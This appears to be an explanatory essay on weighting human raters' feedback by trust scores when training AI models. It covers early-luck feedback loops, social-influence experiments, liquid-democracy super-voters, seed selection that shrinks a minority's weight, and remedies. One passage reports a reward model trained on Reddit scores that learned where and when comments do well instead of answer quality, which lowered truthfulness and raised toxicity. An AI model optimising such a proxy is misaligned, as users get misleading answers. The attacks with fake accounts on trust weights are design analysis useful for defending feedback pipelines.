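A rater can gain lasting influence through early luck, without lying or being unusually good. People can only vouch for raters they have come across, and they come across trusted raters more often, perhaps because a forum shows those raters' posts first or a developer sends those raters more work. More people then vouch for the trusted raters, which raises their scores and brings them still more attention. A lucky early lead can grow this way, and training that weights feedback by these scores will give those raters more influence.

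### Two equally good raters

Suppose Ann and Ben judge answers equally well and start with one unit of trust each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each vouches for either Ann or Ben, adding one unit to that rater's trust. The chance that a newcomer picks a given rater is proportional to the trust that rater already has. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

The first vouch is a coin toss. If Ann gets it, she has two of the three units and a two-thirds chance of getting the next one. The probability that the first three vouches go to Ann, Ann and Ben, in that order, is

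1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The two other orders that give Ann two vouches and Ben one also have a probability of 1/12 each, so that outcome has a total probability of 1/4. Ann gets all three vouches with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. By symmetry, the two outcomes that favour Ben each have a probability of 1/4 too.

The same thing happens with any number of vouches n. A particular order that gives Ann k of them has probability k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!, and there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the probability that Ann gets k vouches, which is 1/(n + 1) for every k. So in the long run, Ann's share of the trust is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and half of all runs end at least as unequal as 75 to 25. The effective number of raters averages about 1.6 instead of 2.

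Within a single run, the earliest vouches mostly determine the share, which soon settles and then barely moves. Whoever gets the first vouch has a 75% chance of finishing ahead, while the thousandth makes almost no difference. Because the share is so stable, it can be mistaken for a measure of who is better.

Skill helps, but slowly. If newcomers are 10% more likely to choose Ann than Ben when the two have equal trust, Ann's share eventually approaches 100%, far more than her small advantage justifies. But after 1,000 vouches, Ben is still ahead in about a third of runs.

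How vouches end up divided depends on how closely people follow reputation. If a rater's chance of receiving a vouch rises only with the square root of their trust, the vouches for two equally good raters drift back towards an even split, but if it rises with the square, one of them ends up with nearly every vouch. Finding out which of these is closest to real behaviour would require data on how people vouch.

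### Experiments with early luck

The best-known evidence comes from music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

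In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them at random. The layout may not explain all of that increase, because 74% of the participants in the second experiment were female, compared with 36% in the first.

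Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads. The variation in share matters more for trust scores, because a rater's training weight depends on how much trust they have, not only on their rank.

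In a later experiment, reported in *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a news site a single fake upvote or downvote and left others alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A fake upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) calls this path dependence, meaning that the final score depends on the order in which votes arrive.

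Fake downvotes had no lasting effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that they attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes, which roughly cancelled out. On that site at least, users corrected fake downvotes but not fake upvotes. The size of the effect also varied by topic and by whether people were reading friends or enemies.

In 2014 a team led by Arnout van de Rijt gave randomly chosen people early success on several websites. On Kickstarter, the team donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding yet, according to the State University of New York. Of the projects that received a donation, 70% attracted further donors, compared with 35% of the others (39% by another account). Larger donations did not bring proportionally more success, which suggests that this feedback loop is weaker than the urn's.

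The results for online petitions were less clear. In the team's test of 200 petitions, adding signatures had no significant effect on how many people signed afterwards. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test in 2016 with 400 petitions that were more closely matched and a wider range of added signatures. This time, the more signatures they added, the more people signed.

None of these experiments involved raters vouching for one another. Trying a song or casting an upvote takes little effort, so people may copy others more readily there than when they audit a colleague's work. Still, the experiments suggest that public trust scores would probably have some influence on whom people trust next.

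### Always choosing the most trusted

A system can also create the loop by itself. Kamvar and colleagues tested this with 20 honest file-sharers and no seeds. When everyone downloaded from the available source with the highest EigenTrust score, one participant gained more and more trust and was on course to supply virtually every file it could. A different participant became dominant in each run. Participants also differed in which files they had and how often they were online, so the outcome wasn't purely luck.

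The remedy was to use the rule from the attack simulations, which picks sources at random in proportion to trust and reserves 10% of choices for newcomers. The busiest participant then supplied 8% of the files, compared with an equal share of 5%, and the method avoided bad files just as well as before.

However, choosing in proportion to trust is the same rule as in the urn, so it prevents a monopoly but doesn't necessarily correct an early lead. The test also measured loads after only 20 rounds of requests. Sending the hardest or best-paid comparisons to the most trusted raters would be closer to the version that failed.

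In EigenKarma, the loop could start with people who post a lot. One reader of *EigenKarma* objected that the system favoured them, and expected the results to lean towards them and whoever they upvoted most, even if outsiders disagreed with them. The announcement conceded that if everybody used the system, many people would gather around charismatic leaders. It argued that good judges of character would cut their links to such groups. That may be true, but they would first have to notice that a leader's reputation was undeserved.

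Critics once feared a similar loop in web search, where pages with many links rank highly, attract visitors and so gain more links. In 2006 Santo Fortunato and colleagues tested this prediction against web traffic data and found that popular sites received far fewer visits than it implied. They explained that people search for many different things, so a specific query can lead to a page that would never rank highly for a general one. Search engines have changed a great deal since, but the finding suggests that separate trust scores for each subject would spread attention among more raters, if there were enough data to calculate them.

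### Super-voters

Vote delegation is the closest thing to a real-world test of accumulated trust. In a *liquid democracy*, members can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) notes that researchers have considered PageRank and similar scores as voting weights in such systems.

The German Pirate Party adopted a liquid democracy platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. Lange (2012), in *LiquidFeedback*, compared the platform to a role-playing game in which players build up a character by collecting delegations. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed the platform's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users and nearly 500,000 votes. Most members received no delegations, and only 38 ever voted with more than 100. Over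 time, delegations became more unequal and fewer were mutual, as small groups who delegated to one another gave way to a few "super-voters" with many followers.

Shared views only partly explain why members delegated their votes to super-voters. Before a delegation, the member and their chosen delegate had voted the same way on 61% of the proposals they had both voted on, compared with 51% for two members chosen at random. Delegates were also much more active than other members. People may have chosen them because they saw them most often, or because they sensibly preferred people who took the work seriously, but the records don't show which.

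The super-voters used their power sparingly. 84.9% of the results would have been the same without delegations. When members held enough votes to decide a result, they reversed it only about a third of the time, and those with the most votes did so relatively less often. They also tended to side with the majority. Kling and colleagues suspect that social pressure restrained them, because votes were public and followers could withdraw a delegation at any time. They warn that this restraint might not last.

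Raters would face less of that pressure, since nobody outside the company normally sees their judgments. The appearance of unequal power also harmed the party. Many members stopped using the platform during a debate about whether super-voters were democratic. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) quotes a report in *Der Spiegel* that one super-voter's "vote was like a decree", although that person held no party office.

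Delegated power is even more concentrated in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote with digital tokens. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 DAOs. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98%. But people can buy tokens, so some of this concentration reflects wealth, and data from a single point in time can't show how much came from early reputation.

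### When delegation makes decisions worse

Concentrating votes can make a group less accurate even if everyone delegates to someone more accurate than themselves. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a correct answer, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one person who is right 80% of the time, each vote is more likely to be right than before, but the group's accuracy falls from about 98% to 80%.

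*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) proves that delegation does no harm in large groups if the largest number of votes one person holds grows more slowly than the group, and if delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least a fixed amount. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) recounts an earlier result by Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, who found that no purely local way of delegating always beats direct voting, but that a central limit on how many votes anyone can hold can make delegation at least as accurate.

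Gölz and colleagues doubt that such a limit would work in politics, because people can evade it by privately agreeing to copy a popular member's vote. Copying would be harder for raters if the developer gave them different comparisons and didn't show them each other's answers.

Their own proposal is that members name two people they trust, and the system gives the vote to whichever of them would end up with fewer. To see why this helps, consider a model in which members join one by one. Each delegates with probability d to an earlier member chosen at random, and otherwise votes directly. If the founder controls S of the t votes so far, the newcomer's vote also reaches the founder with probability d × S/t. The expected number of votes therefore grows as

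S_(t+1) = (1 + d/t) × S_t

which is another loop in which votes attract votes, although nobody here is following reputation. With d = 0.5 and 10,000 members, the founder can expect about 113 votes. With 100 million members, it would be 100 times as many. If every delegating member names two people, the same growth adds only about one vote to the largest total.

That guarantee covers random choices. In simulations, the method also worked well when people favoured popular members in proportion to their popularity. When members' chances of being named rose with the square of their popularity, nearly everyone named the same person twice and one member got almost all the votes. Choosing between the two names by coin toss didn't help, so the benefit comes from giving the vote to the less popular of the two. A developer could collect two vouches from each rater and count only the one for the less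 trusted person, although this would sometimes discard a well-earned vouch.

### From upvotes to a reward model

Votes shaped by early luck can affect an AI model even if nobody calculates a trust score. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. They labelled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. The reward model predicted these labels correctly 70.8% of the time, and they then used it to train six small language models.

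Suppose a comment scores 100 and a reply to it would have scored 34, too low to count as rewarding. If a lucky first upvote raises the reply's score by 25%, the average effect Muchnik and colleagues measured on a similar site, the reply scores 42.5 and counts as rewarding. If the original comment gets the lucky upvote instead, its score rises to 125, and a reply with 45 points drops from 45% to 36% of the comment's score and no longer counts as rewarding. Scott and Roberts did not measure this effect, so nobody knows how many of their labels it changed.

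Scott and Roberts found that Reddit scores reward something other than accuracy. After training on ordinary chat prompts with the Reddit reward model, all six language models became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Five of the six also became less toxic, and all became slightly better at recognising humour. They write that truthfulness fell under all conditions, but their table shows that when the models were trained on Reddit conversations instead, it fell in three and rose in the other three.

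In another test, which bears more directly on reputation, they gave a second reward model the name of each comment's community and the time of posting. It predicted Reddit scores better than the first, but a language model trained with it had a toxicity score of 0.100, compared with 0.041 for one trained with the first reward model and 0.058 for the untrained model. The second reward model had apparently learned where and when comments do well, which is a poor guide to what makes a good answer. A developer can remove the time of posting from the data, but the effect of an early upvote is harder to remove because it is already part of the score.

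### Weakening the loop

The urn also lets us compare remedies. Ann and Ben are still equally good, so an ideal method would leave each with about half the trust. The table shows the standard deviation of Ann's share after 1,000 vouches, which is roughly how far a typical run ends from 50%.

| Rule | Typical distance from an equal split |
|---|---|
| Vouches follow current trust | 29 percentage points |
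| Older vouches lose 1% of their value with each new one | 32 points |
| 10% of vouches go to a rater picked at random | 18 points |
| Both of the previous rules | 13 points |
| 50% of vouches go to a rater picked at random | 4 points |
| Nobody can have more than 10 units of trust | 0 points |

Decay, which MeritRank applies to old feedback, makes the problem slightly worse by itself. It keeps the total amount of trust small, so each new vouch can still shift the shares, and someone whose share falls close to zero has little chance of recovering. After tens of thousands of vouches, either Ann or Ben would almost certainly have nearly all the trust. Decay becomes useful once some vouches go to people regardless of their trust, because it then helps reduce the effect of early luck.

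A cap like LipschiTrust's works quickly because the leader stops gaining and the other rater catches up, but it also hides real differences. Even if Ann were much better than Ben, both would reach 10 units and get the same weight.

Random audits avoid this problem. If the developer picks whose work to check without looking at trust scores, a rater's popularity no longer affects how much evidence the developer gathers about them. Suppose Ann and Ben are audited equally often, and trust is divided in proportion to the number of judgments the auditors approve. If the auditors approve 90% of Ann's judgments and 60% of Ben's, Ann eventually holds 60% of the trust and Ben 40%, regardless of who was lucky at the start. An auditor who knows that Ann is famous may still judge her work more leniently, which is another reason to hide names.

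A volunteer site can hide trust scores while members decide whom to assess, even though it can't easily make that choice for them. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) proposes encrypting delegations until voting closes, so that nobody can see who is already popular. In simulations based on real voting data, this spread voting power more widely than public delegation did. The paper also proposes letting voters name backup delegates and cast a reserve vote of their own. When simulated attackers disabled the most popular delegates, these measures together cut the share of lost votes from 26% to 3%. A site that uses vouches could publish new trust scores only once a month, though members would still know who had been popular the month before.

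Starting everyone with more trust would also help, because the first few vouches would matter less. If Ann and Ben begin with ten units each instead of one, the share of runs that end at 75 to 25 or worse falls from half to about 2%. But an attacker who opened 97 fake accounts would then receive 970 units.

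## Who chooses the first trusted people, and whose views lose weight

No method can resist fake accounts unless it trusts some people in advance, as the example of the copied network showed. Somebody has to choose those people, and the choice influences every later weight.

A developer can't avoid the problem by dropping the seeds (the first trusted people). TriTrust-PBRL has none, for example, but the majority of its raters determines which direction of preference counts as right.

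### Designers and email addresses

Kamvar and colleagues wanted the users of their file-sharing network, rather than a central authority, to define and enforce its ethics. Yet they suggest choosing only "a very few" seeds, such as the network's designers, because a single seed who belonged to a malicious collective would compromise the scores. Designers and early users also have less reason to wreck something they built. Kamvar and colleagues leave a thorough study of how to choose seeds to others.

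This is sensible advice for file sharing, because people with different opinions can agree on whether a song plays or a program contains a virus. They disagree much more about what makes a good answer, and the designers of an AI model are not typical of its users.

Choosing fewer seeds makes it less likely that any of them is dishonest, but it also lets a dishonest seed do more damage. Suppose 5% of the people a developer might choose are secretly dishonest. The chance of choosing at least one of them is 14% with three seeds and 64% with 20. But one seed out of three receives a third of the restarts. If that seed and some accomplices trust only one another, they keep at least a third of the weight, while one seed out of 20 could be sure of only a twentieth. The same tradeoff applies to seeds who are honest but have eccentric views.

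Tournesol has many more seeds, and in effect it lets institutions choose them by giving out email addresses. According to *Tournesol*, the site's managers maintain the list of trusted domains by hand and publish it. Typical trusted domains are epfl.ch, from a Swiss technical university where several of the paper's authors work, and who.int, from the World Health Organization. Addresses at gmail.com and proton.me don't qualify, because one person can easily open several.

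The list is meant only to stop fake accounts, but it favours people who work or study at large institutions. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post asking for help with the project, invites students, professors and researchers to sign in with their institutional email addresses. A farmer or a self-employed translator would usually need somebody to vouch for them.

*Tournesol* acknowledges that accepting only these addresses would be "very exclusive", so the site added vouching. But under the 2023 settings, an outsider could still need vouches from eight seeds to match the trust that a university employee gets from an email address, even if those seeds vouched for no one else. The small capped vote for untrusted contributors reduces this gap, but only when few other untrusted accounts judge the same video. The paper leaves open how contributors could help govern the list securely.

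### Eighty raters and twenty

Suppose that 100 raters are equally competent, but 80 share one view of what makes a good answer and 20 share another. Let m be the minority's share of the total weight and s the share of restarts that go to its members. The majority gives a fraction c of its trust to the minority, and the minority gives a fraction d of its trust to the majority. With a restart probability of 0.2, the final scores satisfy

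m = 0.2s + 0.8 × [c(1 − m) + (1 − d)m]

which gives

m = (0.2s + 0.8c) / (0.2 + 0.8(c + d))

If each group gives 90% of its trust to its own members and all the seeds are in the majority, then c = d = 0.1, s = 0 and m = 0.08/0.36 = 0.222. The minority makes up 20% of the raters but ends up with slightly more than 20% of the trust, even though it has no seeds. Choosing seeds in proportion to each group's size makes s = 0.2 and raises m to 0.333.

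The minority does well here because its members favor their own group much more strongly than the majority's members do, even though both groups keep 90% of their trust inside. If raters ignored group membership, the 80 majority members would give 20% of their trust to the minority, and the 20 minority members would give 80% of theirs to the majority. Each group instead gives the other 10%, which is a much larger reduction for the minority. The table shows how the result changes with the amount of trust that crosses between the groups.

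| Majority's trust going to minority | Minority's trust going to majority | Minority's weight, all seeds in majority | Minority's weight, seeds by headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 29% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 7% | 20% |

In the last row, each group gives the other the same total amount of trust, since 2.5% of 80 units and 10% of 20 units are both 2 units. This could happen if most of the trust between the groups came from mutual friendships. With all the seeds in the majority, the minority loses two-thirds of its influence, although its members judge as well as everyone else. Even in the first row, where nobody favours their own group, the minority loses a fifth of its influence because of the choice of seeds.

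If each group is united behind a different answer, the majority wins in every row. The weights can change the winner when the majority is divided. Suppose 60% of the majority prefer answer A, while the other 40% and the whole minority prefer B. With equal votes, B wins by 52 to 48. If the minority has 7% of the weight, and trust within the majority is unrelated to opinions about this pair, A wins with 56% of the weight.

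A developer would not notice this problem from the effective number of raters. If the members of each group share its weight equally, the last row gives an effective number of 90 out of 100, which looks healthy. The formula measures only how concentrated the weights are, so a developer would have to compare the groups' shares directly to see who lost weight.

### When a group approves of itself

A group can also earn a high score because its members approve of one another, even if they treat everyone else badly. In *Eigenmorality*, Aaronson imagines a society where 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the remaining 2%, whom they recognise by a trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are kind to each other and cruel to the rest in return. Aaronson's measure of morality rates the 98% as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil.

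One round of the calculation with 100 people shows why. Everyone starts with one credit, and a person gains the credits of those they are kind to (including themselves) and loses the credits of those they are cruel to. Each member of the large group gets 98 − 2 = 96 credits, and each member of the small group gets 2 − 98 = −96. Further rounds only move these totals further from zero.

EigenTrust would give a different result for this society, because each person has only one unit of trust to give. No trust crosses between the groups, so c and d are zero and the formula reduces to m = s. The small group's weight then depends only on who the seeds are. It gets no weight if they all belong to the 98%, and all of the weight if they all belong to the 2%.

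Aaronson regards the missing history as perhaps the measure's most glaring flaw. The computer scientist Luca Trevisan had pointed out that it can't distinguish a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes from an ethnic minority of the same size that people hate for being different. Aaronson suggests fixing this by considering who started the hostility and what they knew. A moral person would then be someone who starts hostilities only against people they have good reason to think immoral.

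Something similar could work for raters. A developer could count distrust only when it came with a reason, such as an error found in an audit. But a majority can also hurt a minority by not vouching for its members, and people don't normally have to explain why they haven't vouched for someone.

The choice of scale also affects who scores well. Tyler Singer-Clark, a former student of Aaronson, tested two versions of the measure in a tournament between simple programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. The program that always cooperated came first on a scale from 0 to 1, where being kind to a bad player never lowers a program's score, but fell below the median on a scale from −1 to 1, where programs earn credit for punishing bad players. EigenTrust's rule of setting negative trust to zero resembles the first version, so a developer who adopts it has taken a side, perhaps unknowingly,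 on whether kindness to bad players should count against someone.

Aaronson accepts that choosing a measure is itself a moral judgment, so no such measure can be the ultimate basis of morality. He replies that Google's ranking isn't the ultimate basis of importance either, but people still find it useful. He also accepts that "eigendemocracy", a proposal to use trust networks in political decisions, would produce evil results if the public regarded people with evil beliefs as experts, but argues that ordinary democracy would too. He claims only that eigendemocracy might do better than ordinary democracy on average in present-day societies, particularly where experts agree and the public already recognises them as experts.

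The comparison with democracy is fair for a whole society that has gone wrong, but less reassuring for a minority within one. The 2% with long noses keep 2% of the weight in an equal vote, but they can lose even that in a trust network whose seeds all belong to the other group. Aaronson would let a small group block a decision if the main group strongly trusted its members on the topic, for instance because they included many of the experts. This would protect minorities that the majority already respects, but not the long-nosed 2%.

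Aaronson also concedes a practical problem raised by a commenter named Rahul. Google could learn from links because people had other reasons for making them. If a trust network existed only to settle political questions, people could decide which outcome they wanted and then claim to trust whichever experts supported it. Aaronson had no very good answer. Vouches that serve only to set raters' weights would invite the same behaviour.

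### What raters are for

Whether it is wrong for the minority to lose weight depends on why the developer asks people for feedback. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public.

Raters who extend the designers' judgment should answer as the designers would if they had time. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. Designers are the natural first trusted people here, and trust weighting is convenient because it lets a few people influence the weights of thousands of raters they have never met. Checking raters' answers against the designers' own still seems better. The minority can't complain that the sample is unrepresentative, since nobody claimed it represented the public. Coyne adds that using raters this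 way keeps responsibility for the model clearly with the developer, and suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

Trust weighting is easiest to defend when raters provide evidence about facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Better judges should then count for more, if trust identifies them. In the example it doesn't, because both groups are equally competent. If all 100 raters make independent errors, the weighting probably loses little accuracy, since the effective number of raters is still 90.

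The loss of accuracy is larger if people with the same outlook make the same mistakes. Suppose each group shares a single error, and the two groups' errors are independent and equally large on average. The average squared error of the combined judgment is then proportional to m² + (1 − m)², where m is the minority's share of the weight. This is 0.68 when the minority has its headcount share of 20%, and 0.88 when it has 7%. It is lowest, at 0.50, when the groups have equal weight. Accuracy alone can therefore justify giving a minority with a different outlook more than its headcount share. Coyne makes the related point that people affected by a harm can often foresee it better than outsiders can.

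Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for example about whether it is offensive for a chatbot to repeat words from popular songs. In that case, disagreement among raters is part of what the developer wants to measure. If 20% of people find something offensive and the weights reduce their share to 7%, the model learns that the view is less common than it is. Weighting by trust might still help if raters are asked whether *most people* would be offended, because some raters are probably better at predicting that.

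The raters' role as an authority is the hardest to combine with trust weighting. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether to refuse is also a question of democratic legitimacy. The raters then act as a small legislature. Their authority depends on their being a random or representative sample of the public, and on the developer's agreement to be bound by their decisions.

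That claim is weaker if the developer picks the seeds. Coyne argues that raters can't hold independent authority if designers select them for agreeing with the designers, and choosing seeds for their views would have much the same effect indirectly. Trust weighting also conflicts with panel members' equal standing, because a rater can lose weight over what other people think of them. Members of a liquid democracy, by contrast, can take back the votes they delegate.

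The public could agree to unequal weights, and Coyne lists consent as one of the grounds for authority. But if the 80 raters voted for a rule that cut the other 20 to a 7% share of the weight, it would be hard to say that the minority had consented. The rule would have a much better claim to public consent if most members of both groups accepted it.

Developers could also misdescribe their role. Coyne warns of cases where a company presents raters as independent while keeping much of the control, so that the company appears less responsible for harm. A trust network would make this easy, because a developer could announce that raters' trust in one another had set the weights and leave out that its own staff were the seeds.

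### Is a biased network better than none?

A trust network that is unfair to a minority can still give it more weight than an open vote would. Suppose an attacker adds 900 fake accounts to the 100 raters. With equal votes, the minority has 20 votes out of 1,000, or 2%. With trust weighting, if all the seeds are in the majority and no honest rater vouches for a fake account, the minority has 7% of the weight in the worst row of the table, and the fake accounts have none.

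If the developer has already checked everyone's identity, the minority would have 20% of the weight without trust weighting, rather than 7% with it, so the same network looks much worse. Defending against floods of fake accounts is therefore a strong reason to use trust weights on a website that anyone can join, but a weak one for a paid workforce. The case for using them there depends on trusted people being better judges, which nobody has yet tested with human raters. The imbalance could also grow if raters who start with more trust attract more vouches.

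### Sharing the choice

The most direct remedy is to choose seeds from several groups. In the last row of the table, choosing seeds in proportion to headcount restores the minority's share to exactly 20%. In the second row, the same method raises it to 33%, and no choice of seeds could bring it down to 20%, because the minority already has 22% without any seeds.

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to could instead adjust the final weights, much as pollsters do when a sample has too few people from some group. In the last row, where all the seeds are in the majority, the developer would multiply the minority's weights by 3 and the majority's by about 0.86. Trust would still determine how much of a group's weight each rater in it gets. Coyne allows for weighting by group when raters provide evidence or hold authority.

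Both methods require someone to decide which groups count. Asking raters about their politics or religion is intrusive, and inferring these from their answers may be worse. An attacker might also present a cluster of fake accounts as a neglected community that deserves its own seeds.

Drawing the seeds by lot avoids naming groups. It fits the authority role well, since Coyne bases that role on random selection and cites philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot rather than elect them. But it conflicts with the advice to use very few seeds. If the developer draws three seeds from the 100 raters, the chance that none comes from the minority is 51%. With ten seeds, the chance falls to about 10%.

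A lottery also needs identity checks. If 900 of 1,000 accounts are fake, about nine in ten seeds will be fake. Once the developer has checked everyone, it could restart the walk from each person with equal probability. As long as everyone trusts somebody, this gives the same weights as the lottery does on average, without the variation from one draw to the next. A small panel chosen by lot is mainly useful if its members get time and training to choose carefully whom to trust.

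Publishing the weights would let outsiders check the result, whoever chose the seeds. Aaronson relies on this when discussing groups that build their own parallel world of experts, because anyone could see from the network how little trust reached them from everybody else. But an attacker could also use published weights to decide whom to bribe. Kamvar and colleagues point out that EigenTrust's seeds can stay anonymous. In their simulations, the seeds had above-average scores but rarely the highest ones, so scores alone would not identify them. A developer could publish how it chose the seeds and how much weight each large group received, without naming individuals.

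An appeals process would help people whom the network had missed. A rater with little weight could ask for an audit, with names hidden, by people whose own weight doesn't come from the same seeds. If all 20 minority raters appealed and auditors checked 100 comparisons from each, the developer would pay for 2,000 checks. That seems affordable, and it would work well for questions with correct answers. On questions of taste or politics, the auditors could only check whether they agreed with the rater.

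Separate models would let each community choose its own seeds. The minority would have all the weight in its own model instead of 7% in a shared one, but only a fifth of the whole workforce's data. If errors are independent, the typical error in an average judgment would be about 2.2 times as large. Coyne describes an intermediate approach, jury learning, published by Gordon and colleagues in 2022. It models every rater separately, but whoever deploys the system must still decide, openly, which people or groups should determine its output and in what proportions.

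Separate models suit questions of tone or taste better than questions of fact or questions that affect other people. A community can reasonably want a more formal chatbot, but the correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on what a community prefers, and a chatbot that helps somebody make a weapon also puts people outside the community at risk.

Coyne would instead divide the work by type of question, with separate procedures for choosing raters, instructing them and combining their answers. A developer could use tests and trust weights for medical facts, a representative sample with equal weights for what people find offensive, and a randomly chosen panel for political controversies. This would confine the seeds' influence to questions where expertise matters most. But when a factually complete answer is also offensive, somebody has to decide how much each procedure counts, and Coyne notes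 that this again raises the question of whose judgment to use.
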